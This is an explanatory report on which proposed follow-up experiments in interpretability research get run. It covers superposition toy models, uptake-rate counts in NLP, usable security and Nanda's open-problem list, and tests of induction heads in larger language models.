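# Unrun follow-up experiments in interpretability research: which proposals are pursued, and why

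## What a follow-up experiment is, and the interpretability terms needed

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations a neural network uses to produce its outputs. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that very small networks can store more properties of their input than they have dimensions, and suggested searching trained models for such hidden properties. Within months, other researchers had tried this on artificial data, and about a year later several teams had results from small language models.

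Many proposals in the field have not been followed up. This report examines which proposed experiments researchers go on to run, how long they take to do so, and why they pursue some proposals and not others. In the neighbouring field of natural language processing, Boriceanu, Creanga and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research*, detected later work on roughly half of all proposals, and on fewer when they applied stricter judging.

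A follow-up is an experiment proposed, in a paper or by its readers, as a next step to test, extend or apply a result. An unrun follow-up is one for which no published result has been found, though someone may have done the work privately or under another name. Some proposals stay undone because they were poor ideas.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers to produce an output. Training sets the strengths of the network's connections, so nobody designs the steps between input and output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of reverse engineering those steps into three stages: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. If the test fails, the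 researcher changes either the parts or the hypothesis.

A neuron is one hidden unit of a network. In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, neurons sit in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). These blocks alternate with attention heads, which move information from one word to another.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French". Elhage and colleagues treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, are a familiar example. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that a satisfactory definition is hard to give, and they work with three candidates.

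Interpretability would be much easier if every neuron represented one feature. Some do, such as the neurons in early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads can be polysemantic too. In 2026, researchers reopened the question of how common polysemantic neurons are.

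The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adopts this hypothesis but also cites work in which polysemantic neurons arose incidentally, from noise or from a training penalty that encourages sparse activity.

A small calculation shows how the overlap can work. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues is

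x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is a list of features, and the matrix W compresses it into a shorter list, h = Wx. The transpose Wᵀ expands h back to full length, b is an adjustable constant, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The network does well if its output x′ is close to x.

Suppose there are three features and only two dimensions. Each feature has an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between neighbours: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These arrows are the columns of W, and b is zero.

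| Features switched on | Stored numbers, h | After expansion, Wᵀh | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With one feature on, recovery is perfect. The arrows aren't perpendicular, so the feature also affects the other two readings, which is called interference, but the effect is negative and ReLU removes it. With two features on, each is recovered at half strength. With all three on, they cancel and every reading is zero. If the two stored numbers were neurons, both would be polysemantic, because all three features change the first and two of them change the second.

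Whether superposition helps depends on how often features occur. Suppose each feature is on, with value 1, a fraction p of the time, independently of the others. The triangle's average squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving two features a dimension each and always guessing the average for the third has an error of p(1 − p). The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, and the triangle's is smaller when features are rarer than that. When each feature is on 1% of the time, the triangle's error is about 65 times smaller, and when each is on half the time, it is more than twice as large.

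Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a network to represent 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions. Without the ReLU, the network kept the five most important features, however rare the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were common, but packed in extra ones as they became rarer, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in other shapes. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes how the arrows can form regular polygons, given suitable sizes. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, and a lot of later work starts from that doubt.

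### Tools and tests

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features. Training penalises it for inaccurate copies and for using many features at once. In the example above, a successful SAE trained on enough pairs of stored numbers would find the three arrows without being given the original list x. In a real model, nobody knows the true list, so researchers can't check the SAE's result against it.

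A circuit is a small set of connected model components that accounts for one behaviour. In an image model, for example, detectors of windows, wheels and car bodies may feed a detector of cars. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching off or replacing a component to see what the model can no longer do. In the toy example, suppose only the first feature is on. Setting the second and third columns of W to zero changes nothing in the output, while setting the first to zero removes the output. This is evidence that the first column produces the output on this input, but it is not evidence about inputs where the other features are on.

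A baseline is a simpler method that a new method must beat to show that it adds something. Elhage and colleagues used the version without the ReLU as a baseline. A common baseline for SAEs is a linear probe, a plain classifier trained on activations with labelled examples. In an untrained-network control, the researcher applies the method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the results look as good as those from the trained network, they cannot be evidence of what the network learned in training.

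### Five kinds of follow-up

The toy-model paper can illustrate each kind of follow-up. A replication repeats the original experiment to see whether the result holds. This is easy here because the authors released code that reproduces several of their figures. A control or baseline checks whether something simpler could explain the result. An extension to larger models might look for the triangles and pentagons inside a working language model, where the features are unknown and the space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

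An application puts the result to use. Sharkey and colleagues list several uses the field hopes for, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting how a model will act in new situations.

The fifth kind is new theory, which took longer to arrive for the toy model. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gave a mathematical account of the model's shapes more than three years after the original paper. It starts from the observation that the features in trained toy models together use nearly all the available capacity. In the triangle above, for example, each of the three features has two thirds of a dimension by the usual measure, which adds up to the full two dimensions. Assuming capacity is full, the paper proves that features must divide into separate subspaces and form a tight frame within each one. A tight frame is a set of arrows that covers every direction equally,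 as the triangle does. Theory fits awkwardly in a list of experiments, but researchers propose it in the same closing paragraphs of their papers, and it competes for the same researchers' time.

Boriceanu and colleagues sort proposals into limitation fixes, extensions, new directions and applications. These classes describe a proposal's role in the paper that makes it, whereas the five kinds describe what the next researcher would have to do. Controls and replications have no class of their own in the four-way scheme, so a missing control might count as a limitation fix, alongside a plan to make the method faster. Rates computed on these classes therefore cannot show whether researchers neglect experiments that might overturn a result in favour of experiments that build on it.

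### Six fates

| Fate | What happened |
|---|---|
| Run soon | A published result appeared within about a year |
| Run late | A published result appeared, but only after that |
| Partly run | Someone published a piece of the experiment, for instance on a smaller model or without the proposed control |
| Overtaken by events | The question lost its point, because the method fell out of use or another result settled the matter |
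| Run but unpublished | Someone did the work and has said so, but has not published the result |
| Unrun | A search finds no published result, and nothing is known that would place the proposal in another row |

The one-year cutoff is a convention. Deciding what counts as "partly run" is harder, since almost any later paper on the same topic does some of what an earlier one proposed. When Boriceanu and colleagues had two people judge the same proposals, the two often disagreed about experiments that came close to a proposal without matching it.

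The last two rows can look identical from outside. A company's researchers may have the answer in an internal document, or a student may have run the experiment, found nothing and moved on. Unless one of them mentions it, the proposal counts as unrun. "Unrun" therefore means only that someone searched the published record and didn't find the experiment, so a single forgotten workshop paper can show that an entry is wrong.

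### Studying experiments that nobody ran

Journals and preprint servers record what people did, but nobody keeps a register of experiments that people considered and dropped, and the reasons for dropping them mostly go unwritten. Sociologists of science have met this difficulty in other fields. Frickel (2014), in *Absences*, asked how one studies what is not there, and complained that researchers had theorised about absences while neglecting the practical problems of method. Croissant's *Agnotology* (2014) lists the lack of symmetry in explanation among those problems. Unlike an experiment that took place, one that was never run has no participants, dates or budget to examine.

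A second mistake is to explain why some follow-ups are late by looking only at those that were eventually run. Suppose that of 100 experiments proposed in 2022, 30 have results by the end of 2023, ten more get them in 2026, and 60 never do. A historian writing in 2025 sees 30 quick follow-ups and no late ones. A historian writing in 2027 sees ten late ones and may attribute their lateness to whatever they have in common. For example, the ten might all have needed few resources, but the 60 that nobody has looked at may have needed just as few. Surprising results also get more attention than confirmations, so the late follow-ups that people remember are likely to be the ones that contradicted expectations.

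Well-known cases can still show, step by step, how a delay came about, but they can't show how often such delays happen, and on their own they are weak evidence about the causes. Gaudet (2014), in *Absence and Presence in Science*, a reply to Frickel and Croissant, supports Frickel's call for several cases and for causal analysis that covers both what an absence does and how it came about. For unrun follow-ups, the cases would have to include some experiments that nobody has run yet.

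The better design is to collect every follow-up proposed in a set of papers before knowing what became of it, then check later work to see which were pursued. Boriceanu and colleagues did this, but their approach has limits. Researchers have had little time to follow up on recent papers, and a later paper may do the proposed work in different terms or without citing the source. Even a perfect search would miss proposals that no one wrote down. Gaudet distinguishes the knowledge gaps that scientists consider when they plan from those they don't consider at all, and lists of future work contain only a sample of the first kind.

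### Undone science

Sociologists call neglected research "undone science". In *Science Studies and Activism*, Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues (2002) urged other scholars in their field to study projects not begun and methods dismissed out of hand, as well as the controversies that usually attract attention. One part of this was what they called "the problem of undone science", the possibility that a field's whole portfolio of research is systematically distorted. They suggested that a topic often goes unstudied because no group has both the money and the interest to study it. They admitted that there is no agreed measure of the right balance, so no one can prove that a field is unbalanced.

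*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) gave the standard definition of undone science as areas of research that are unfunded, incomplete or ignored, but that social movements or other civil society groups think could have broad benefit. In one of its four cases, people living beside refineries and chemical plants in California and Louisiana used cheap "buckets" to sample the air for a few minutes when pollution seemed worst. Regulators who wanted a broad picture took 24-hour samples every sixth day. The residents' data had some standing because both sides used the same laboratory analysis. But Louisiana wrote its limits as averages over hours or a year, so officials had a ready reason to dismiss samples that covered only a few minutes.

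Parts of this apply well to interpretability. The field has no air-quality regulator, but an accepted metric can have the same double effect, making one newcomer's result comparable with earlier work and another's easy to ignore. Frickel and colleagues also describe "undoable science", for which neither the means nor the money exist, such as testing each of many thousands of chlorinated chemicals separately. Some unrun follow-ups may be of this sort. They also borrow the sociologist Matthias Gross's distinction between known gaps that people think worth filling and gaps that people think dangerous or not worth the effort. A missing experiment can seem worth running to the person who proposed it, but dangerous or not worth the effort to everyone else in the field.

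*What is ‘undone computer science’?* (Enguehard, Munch-Maccagnoni and Naibo, 2026) extends the idea beyond social movements to neglect within computer science itself. One of its examples is the "hardware lottery", Sara Hooker's name for the way ideas succeed or fail depending on the hardware available at the time. Graphics chips built for video games happened to suit deep learning, and approaches that needed other hardware fared worse. This wider version is the closest to interpretability follow-ups, because the people who propose them are nearly always insiders.

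The original concept of undone science fits unrun follow-ups less well. *Science as Social Struggle*, Raza's review of Hess's 2016 book on the subject, quotes Hess's description of undone science as "a structured absence that emerges from relations of inequality". When a paper on sparse autoencoders lacks a control experiment, there is rarely a disadvantaged public asking for it or an industry with reason to prevent it. Hess (2022), in *Undone Science and Social Movements*, also applies the concept to the research field and its relations with the rest of society, whereas a follow-up may be a week's work for one person. The term also implies that somebody ought to do the research, which "unrun follow-up" does not. To call an unrun follow-up undone science in the full sense, a critic would have to identify who would gain from the result and show that the way the field distributes money, access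 or recognition keeps them from getting it.

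## How many proposed follow-ups are taken up: three counts

An uptake rate is the share of proposed follow-ups that later published work carries out. It depends on which sentences count as proposals, where one looks for later work, how closely that work must match the proposal, and how many years are allowed. Three counts made in very different ways gave rates of 50%, 6% and 14%. The 14% comes from a list of problems in mechanistic interpretability, and the other two come from neighbouring parts of computer science.

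### Language-processing papers: about half

Boriceanu and colleagues extracted 72,070 proposals from 23,113 papers in the ACL Anthology, the archive of the main publications in natural language processing. The papers date from 1979 to 2025 and come from three conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and one journal (TACL). They contain about three proposals each, but Boriceanu and colleagues left out papers in which they found none.

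Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, did the final extraction. It received each paper's conclusion and future-work sections, or the last 800 tokens (roughly 600 words) when the software found no such section. It was instructed to keep sentences about work that someone will or could do, and to discard reports of results, acknowledgements and remarks that more work is needed without naming any. It then sorted the proposals into the four classes described earlier. Limitation fixes made up 49%, extensions 30%, new directions 15% and applications 6%. It still kept some vague proposals, such as an example in the paper's appendix that the techniques could be extended to other domains, with no particular experiment named.

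The next step was to find later papers that might have done the work. Some candidates cited the original paper. To catch follow-ups that didn't, Boriceanu and colleagues joined each proposal to its paper's abstract, compared the result with the abstracts of later papers, and computed a score:

s = 0.7 × s(semantic) + 0.3 × s(BM25)

The semantic term measures closeness in meaning, using a neural network designed for scientific papers. BM25 is a standard search formula that measures shared words. The researchers kept candidates scoring at least 0.45 and forwarded at most five per proposal. They found no candidate for 16.3% of proposals and counted these as not taken up.

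Gemini then judged each pair from the proposal, some context from the original paper and the candidate's abstract, but not the candidate's full text. It was told to check whether the two papers worked on the same kind of problem and, if so, whether the candidate did the specific thing proposed, and to answer "yes", "partial" or "no". The instructions reserve "partial" for papers on the same topic where "the specific work is not actually done". Boriceanu and colleagues nonetheless counted a proposal as taken up if any candidate received a "yes" or a "partial". By that count, later papers took up 36,017 of the 72,070 proposals, or 50.0%.

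This definition is more generous than the one at the head of this section, which requires later work to carry out the proposal and so would exclude a "partial". All the rates in the paper combine the two verdicts, so readers can't tell how far the figure would fall without the partial matches.

To check the judge, two people from outside the author team labelled 200 proposals. Half were proposals that Gemini had counted as taken up, and half were ones it had rejected, including 50 near-misses. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

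κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

One annotator counted 37% of the proposals as taken up and the other counted 52%. At those rates they would agree about 49% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.38 means they agreed on about 69% of the proposals. Because two careful readers differed on nearly a third of the proposals, an automatic judge cannot give an exact rate.

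The paper's conservative estimate uses the stricter annotator's judgments. This annotator accepted 73 of the 100 proposals that Gemini had counted as taken up. Multiplying 50.0% by 0.73 gives 36.5%, which Boriceanu and colleagues report as approximately 37%. The correction removes false matches but doesn't add follow-ups that Gemini wrongly rejected. Adding them would barely change the estimate by the stricter annotator's standard, because this annotator found only one follow-up among the 100 rejected proposals.

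The other annotator accepted 79 of Gemini's 100 positives, which gives a rate of about 40%, but also accepted 23 of the 50 near-misses that Gemini had rejected. If every rejected proposal were like those near-misses, the rate would be about 62%. The true rate by this standard must be lower, because the same annotator accepted only one of the 50 ordinary rejections. These estimates are rough because the 200 proposals weren't a representative sample, but two people applying the same definition could plausibly arrive at 37% and at something over 40%.

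The paper's appendix contains another sign of loose matching. It ranks authors by how many of other people's proposals their papers addressed, and one author with eight papers in the collection gets credit for 1,042 proposals, or about 130 per paper. A single paper is unlikely to carry out 130 separate proposals, so a few papers with broad abstracts probably matched many loosely related suggestions.

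The search could also have undercounted follow-ups. Boriceanu and colleagues tabulate where the follow-ups appeared, and all of them were in the same four venues. The search would have missed any follow-up at a machine-learning conference, in a workshop or on a blog. This would be a serious gap in a count of interpretability research, much of which appears on websites and in code notebooks.

#### When, which and by whom

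Among the proposals that someone took up, the median delay was two years. About 48% had a follow-up by the next calendar year, 63% within two years and 79% within five. The mean was 4.85 years, but it is not very reliable. Only 3% of the follow-ups came between six and ten years after the proposal, while 18% came after more than ten, and interest in an idea seldom fades and then revives on that scale. Boriceanu and colleagues suspect that wrong publication years explain some of the extreme delays. Such errors would distort the mean far more than the median.

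These percentages leave out the proposals that nobody took up. About 24% of all proposals had a detected follow-up by the next year, 31% within two years and 39% within five. The newest papers, from 2024 and 2025, lower these figures somewhat.

Later papers took up 65.8% of proposed applications, 53.8% of extensions, 53.7% of new directions and 44.7% of limitation fixes. The 21-point gap between applications and limitation fixes matters to anyone worried about missing controls, but part of it may come from the method. A paper that applies an old technique to a new task will probably mention the task in its abstract, while a repair to a known weakness may take up one paragraph in the middle of a paper, where a judge reading only abstracts can't see it.

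The topic mattered about as much as the type. Boriceanu and colleagues grouped the proposals into 14 themes and found that the share taken up ranged from 37.3% for defences against adversarial attacks to 62.5% for work on how sentences express who did what to whom. They note that the themes with high rates tend to have settled benchmarks and active communities. None of the 14 themes is interpretability, so the overall rate of 50% can't be assumed to apply to it.

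In 93.1% of cases, the follow-up shared no author with the original paper; 5.3% shared an author, and the rest were unclear. The 93.1% figure fits the idea that anyone can take up a published proposal, though the generous definition of a follow-up inflates it. Most papers on any topic are by other people, so a study that counts more loosely related papers as follow-ups will find a larger share by outsiders.

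### Usable security: eight proposals out of 129

Suray, Klemmer and colleagues (2024) asked a similar question on a much smaller scale in *How the Future Works at SOUPS*, and answered it by hand. They took all 27 papers from the 2019 meeting of SOUPS, the specialist conference on usable security, which is the study of how people cope with things like passwords, software updates and privacy settings. The first author read the papers and marked every passage that suggested future research. There were 129 such passages, spread across all but one of the papers.

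Reading whole papers turned up proposals that an automatic search of the closing sections would miss, because some papers put them next to a particular result. It also showed that nearly half of the proposals were too vague or too broad for one follow-up study to carry out. In 31 cases the passage gave neither a research objective nor a method. In another 31 the objective was too broad, such as finding new ways for apps to make money without advertising or charging for the app.

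In December 2023, Google Scholar showed 1,484 citations of the SOUPS papers. After removing duplicates, works in other languages and works they couldn't obtain, the team had 978 publications. The first author read the title and abstract of each one, along with the passage citing the SOUPS paper, and read further when in doubt.

A publication counted only if it followed a proposal exactly or with minor differences, and its authors showed that they knew of the proposal. Seven publications met both conditions, and together they implemented eight of the 129 proposals, or 6.2%.

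The second condition excludes a lot. One SOUPS paper raised the question of how older adults' privacy behaviour compares with that of the general population. According to Suray and colleagues, a later publication implemented proposals from this paper without acknowledging them, so they didn't count it. Publications that were only close in theme to a proposal were more common than implementations. Others reused a questionnaire, or repeated a study whose authors had never asked for a replication. Suray and colleagues chose not to count these looser cases, so their paper can't be used to work out the rate under a definition like that of Boriceanu and colleagues.

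Even under this strict rule, some verdicts were lenient. Three of the eight successes came from one publication about older adults in India, which followed up a comparison of Indian and American attitudes to sharing security advice. It took up all three proposals in spirit but didn't implement each one exactly. Without it, the count would be five out of 129, or about 4%. It was also the only one of the seven follow-up publications to share an author with the SOUPS paper it followed, so an original author helped with three of the eight implemented proposals. In eight other passages, SOUPS papers announced that their own authors would do the work, and none of those proposals was among the successes.

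The types of proposal that succeeded are a little surprising given the language-processing results. Nobody implemented any of the 49 proposals that named a new target for research. Four of the 24 that asked for a better or extended method succeeded, as did three of the 11 that asked for a study of different people. (Some proposals belong to more than one type.) Many of these resemble limitation fixes, which did worst in the larger study. Eight cases are far too few to overturn a result based on tens of thousands. A plausible reason for the difference is that a strict rule requires a reader to recognise a particular proposal in a later paper, and "repeat this with a broader population" is easier to recognise than a new area of research.

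The study covers one year of one conference, relies mostly on one person's judgment, and assumes that anyone who carries out a proposal will cite the paper it came from. Its 6% is best read as the share of proposals that visibly led to a follow-up, which may differ from the share that someone carried out.

### Nanda's list: 29 problems marked

Only one of the three counts concerns interpretability, and it covers a list written to attract researchers. In December 2022, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list of experiments that newcomers to the field could try. The list is a series of blog posts, one for each of nine categories. Each post explains why the area matters and gives practical advice before listing the problems.

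Nanda brainstormed the list alone, chose concrete problems on which a beginner could make progress, and starred the most exciting. The list leaves out many vaguer problems that may be important. Each problem has a difficulty grade. Grade A means a few days to two weeks for someone with basic training, B means at least several weeks, and C might fill an internship of two or three months. D covers ambitious ideas that still need planning. Nanda described the grades and time estimates as very rough guesses.

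Unlike a follow-up proposed in a sentence at the end of a paper, each problem on this list came with advice, reading and often free software, and the author was recruiting people to work on it. Other things being equal, one would expect a larger share of these problems to be taken up.

Jay Bailey, a reader of the series, turned it into a public Google Sheet, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. Bailey's announcement, *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, says the sheet is mainly meant to let people scan the problems quickly, and should also help them avoid duplicating work. One column is for finished work of any kind, including blog posts, and another is for people who have only started. Anyone who knows of some work can leave a comment, and the sheet's maintainer adds it. A second version, which includes the page *Card View for COP*, is on the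 document site Coda.

The count comes from a prediction market, where people bet on how a question will turn out. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) opened on 20 July 2023, when the table showed existing work for 12 problems. At the start of 2025, the person settling the market found existing work for 29, of which 28 were in the Google Sheet and one was only in the Coda version. That was 14.5% of the 200 problems, and the market resolved at 14%. New entries of existing work had slowed, with the first 12 appearing within about seven months and the next 17 taking more than 17 months.

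#### What the 14% leaves out

Despite the number in its title, the Coda version has 339 numbered entries, and 29 marks are about 9% of those. Neither total is obviously the right denominator, because it is unclear what counts as one problem. Four entries are variations on how small models with three or four layers differ from those with two. Eight others involve comparing two models with software that two further entries propose to build. If nobody builds the software, all ten may stay unmarked, and someone else compiling the list might have counted them as a single project.

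The numerator is also debatable, because a strict judge would exclude some of the work it counts. The market's title refers to problems "solved", but the table's heading is "Existing Work", and some of that work is slight. The Google Sheet includes a student project described in its entry as a partial solution, and preliminary results from a hackathon. One link, to a post on how the parts of a network might fit together, has the note "Conceptually".

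The marks are very uneven across categories. By a count of the entries in the two versions, the three categories at the front of the list compare as follows:

| Category | Entries | Marked in the Coda version | Marked in the Google Sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuits in the wild (behaviours of real language models) | 38 | 4 | 6 |
| Interpreting algorithmic problems | 33 | 4 | 10 |

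Further down the list, the Coda version has marks for one of 45 entries on superposition, three of 59 on techniques and tools, and none of the 38 on training or the 18 on image models. Traders in a companion Manifold market, *In 2025, category distribution for solved problems*, expected 14% of the solved problems to be in toy language models, where neither version of the table has any marks.

In an algorithmic problem, the researcher trains a tiny network on a task such as sorting a list, then works out how the network does it. Many of these problems are easy to start, and easier problems generally seem more likely to be taken up. Across the three categories in the table above, six of the 12 entries with a plain grade of A in the Google Sheet have work listed (50%), compared with ten of the 82 harder entries (12%). Some of this difference could come from reporting, since people may be more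 inclined to report a beginner's project to a table for beginners.

Some of the blank entries had become outdated. In July 2024 Nanda added a note saying that the list was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems, in particular because it has nothing on sparse autoencoders. At about the same time, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, explained why it was publishing its own list. It praised Nanda's for helping people enter the field, but wrote that many of its ideas no longer reflected the frontier. Three entries propose work on a model that the research group CarperAI had not yet released when the list came out. Researchers who passed over such entries in 2024 may have had good reason to.

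#### Blank entries with work behind them

Other entries are blank although somebody did work on them. The two versions of the table expose a few of these, because people updated one and not the other. The following four have no existing work in the Coda version, but the Google Sheet links to some:

- How does a language model add two-digit numbers? The sheet links to an explanation of addition in transformers from October 2023 and to two posts about subtraction.
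- How does a small network solve problems about graphs, meaning sets of points joined by lines? The sheet links to a paper from May 2024.
- Does a network trained to imitate simple abstract machines, called automata, work as theory predicts? The sheet links to a paper from February 2024.
- What happens in the toy model of superposition when some features are much rarer than others? The sheet links to a blog post on this question. (The calculation in the previous section assumed that all features were equally common.)

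The Coda version's latest dated entry is from April 2024, so the graph paper may have come too late for it, but the explanation of addition and the automata paper came out early enough to be included. Linked work also may not fit the problem. For example, the addition entry belongs to a group about larger models, but the subtraction posts study a toy one, so under the previous section's scheme the entry would count as "partly run" at best.

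A fifth case can be seen without a second table. The Coda version has nothing filled in for an entry that invites readers to choose an open problem from the end of *Toy Models of Superposition*. Several teams later looked for hidden features in trained language models, as that paper had suggested, but evidently nobody recorded this in the table.

These cases came to light because two records disagree or because the follow-up is well known, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the roughly 300 blank entries have been followed up. They do show that a blank entry doesn't mean nobody has done the work. Checking that requires a search of the literature and of the blogs and code repositories where beginners post their projects.

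### Why the percentages cannot be compared

| | Boriceanu and colleagues | Suray and colleagues | Nanda's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 72,070, found by a language model | 129, found by a reader | 200 by its title, 339 by its entries |
| What counts as uptake | A later paper does the work or comes near it | A later publication does the work and acknowledges the proposal | Someone reports a post, paper or other document |
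| Where follow-ups can appear | Four language-processing venues | Any available English publication that cites the paper | Anywhere, if someone tells the table's keeper |
| Time allowed | From none to more than 40 years | A little over four years | Two years |
| Result | 50%, or 37% after correction | 6% | 14%, or 9% of entries |

Different definitions of uptake probably explain much of the spread between the three counts. One publication on older adults implemented a SOUPS paper's proposals without mentioning them, and Suray and colleagues scored it as a failure. The judge used by Boriceanu and colleagues would very likely have answered "yes", and would have accepted many of the studies that were only similar in theme. In a table like Nanda's, the result would depend on whether anyone left a comment.

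Differences in follow-up time explain only part of the gap between the three counts. Boriceanu and colleagues publish the delays year by year, so their count can be recalculated with an earlier cutoff. After four years, about as long as the SOUPS papers had, roughly 38% of the language-processing proposals had a detected follow-up. The stricter annotator's correction would lower this to about 28%, which is still more than four times the rate in usable security. After two years, the time allowed for Nanda's list, the figures are about 31% and 23%, compared with 14% or 9% for that list. The remaining differences could come from the definitions, the searches or the fields themselves, and the three counts don't distinguish between these causes.

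Citation searches and self-reporting also miss different follow-ups. A citation search misses work by people who had the same idea independently. Suray and colleagues describe two teams that, unaware of each other, had both studied how system administrators handle updates. Self-reporting leaves out people who never heard of the table or lost interest in it. An established researcher with a paper at a major conference has little reason to add it to a spreadsheet for beginners, so the table may be most likely to omit the most substantial work.

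The counts therefore don't show that interpretability researchers take up fewer proposals than language-processing researchers do, or more than usable security researchers do. Comparisons within a single count are more reliable because the same rules apply to both sides. Applications were taken up more often than limitation fixes under one set of rules, and grade A problems more often than harder ones under another, though the method may favour one side even within a single count.

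Settling the question for interpretability would require a count designed as the previous section describes, one that gives every proposal the same number of years and searches blogs and code repositories as well as conference proceedings. It would also report proposals that someone carried out separately from those that someone only came close to carrying out, since the disagreement between the two annotators suggests that much of the uncertainty comes from telling these apart.

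## Induction heads: testing a small-model result in large models

Researchers often work out a mechanism in a small network, which is easier to analyze, and leave open whether large networks use it too. For example, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, March 2022) proposed that attention heads of one kind, called induction heads, account for most of a language model's ability to learn from its prompt, but it had direct evidence only for small models. A direct test in larger models appeared 28 months later. Another, in February 2025, contradicted the claim as it is usually understood.

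### How an induction head works

In the sequence A B C A, where each letter stands for a token, an induction head makes B the likely next token because B followed A last time. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

1. At the position of B, the previous-token head copies in information from one place back. That position now stores "preceded by A" as well as B itself.
2. At the final A, the induction head compares the current token with this stored information. The match is at B, so the head attends there.
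3. The induction head copies B into the prediction and raises its probability.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the mechanism needs two layers because the positions of B and the second A share no information at first.

To find induction heads, researchers give the model a random sequence twice in a row and measure where each head attends. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) writes the score as

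I = 1/(N − 1) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed from i = N + 1 to i = 2N − 1

where N is the length of the sequence before it repeats and a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. For A B C D A B C D, N is 4. The score averages the attention from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and from the second C to the first D. If those three weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. Because the tokens are random, knowing which words usually go together can't produce a high score.

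### The 2022 claim and its evidence

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. The term has two meanings. In few-shot learning, the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task, and the model has to solve another. More broadly, in-context learning is any improvement in prediction as the text gets longer. Olsson and colleagues chose the broad meaning and measured it like this:

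in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

The score is the model's loss at position 500 minus its loss at position 50, averaged over many texts. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a model that benefits from context has a negative score. A score of −0.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

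Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models. In those with more than one layer, the gap grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which can't build the two-step mechanism, developed neither. The researchers also altered the architecture so that a single layer could do both steps. The gap then grew in one-layer models too, and it grew earlier in two-layer models.

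The best evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" came from ablation in models of one to six layers. The researchers replaced one head's output with zeros, held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, and measured the in-context learning score again. In attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. The researchers were less sure about small models with MLPs, where removing a head can disrupt an MLP that uses its output, even if the head has no important role of its own.

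Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. For these models, they showed that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved, based on only 14 or 15 saved stages of training, and they gave some striking examples. One induction head in the 13-billion-parameter model helped to translate between English, French and German. Another matched lines such as "month, animal" to earlier lines of the same type, with about 65% of its attention on correct positions. The rest of the argument extrapolated from small models. They graded the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large ones. They also raised the possibility that large models form other kinds of cooperating heads at the same time, and that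 these account for more of the in-context learning.

### The follow-ups they left open

Olsson and colleagues regretted not having results from ablating induction heads in large models and wrote that future work could establish the claim more firmly, but they did not explicitly ask anyone to run the experiment. They noted in a footnote that ablating every head in turn takes computation proportional to N^1.33, where N is the number of parameters. A model 1,000 times larger would therefore need about 10,000 times as much computation. They also ran each ablation on 10,000 texts at every saved stage of training.

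The questions they did spell out were narrower. They asked why the score was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. They also asked about heads in their larger models that found the right earlier token but made it less likely. An automatic count like the one by Boriceanu and colleagues would probably have counted these questions but missed the large one, because it discarded general remarks that more work is needed.

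### First tests in larger models

Two outside researchers commented on the paper when it came out. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replication in two-layer models. Tom Lieberum, a master's student in Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in two larger public models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo-2.7B, but his check did not show how much those models depend on them.

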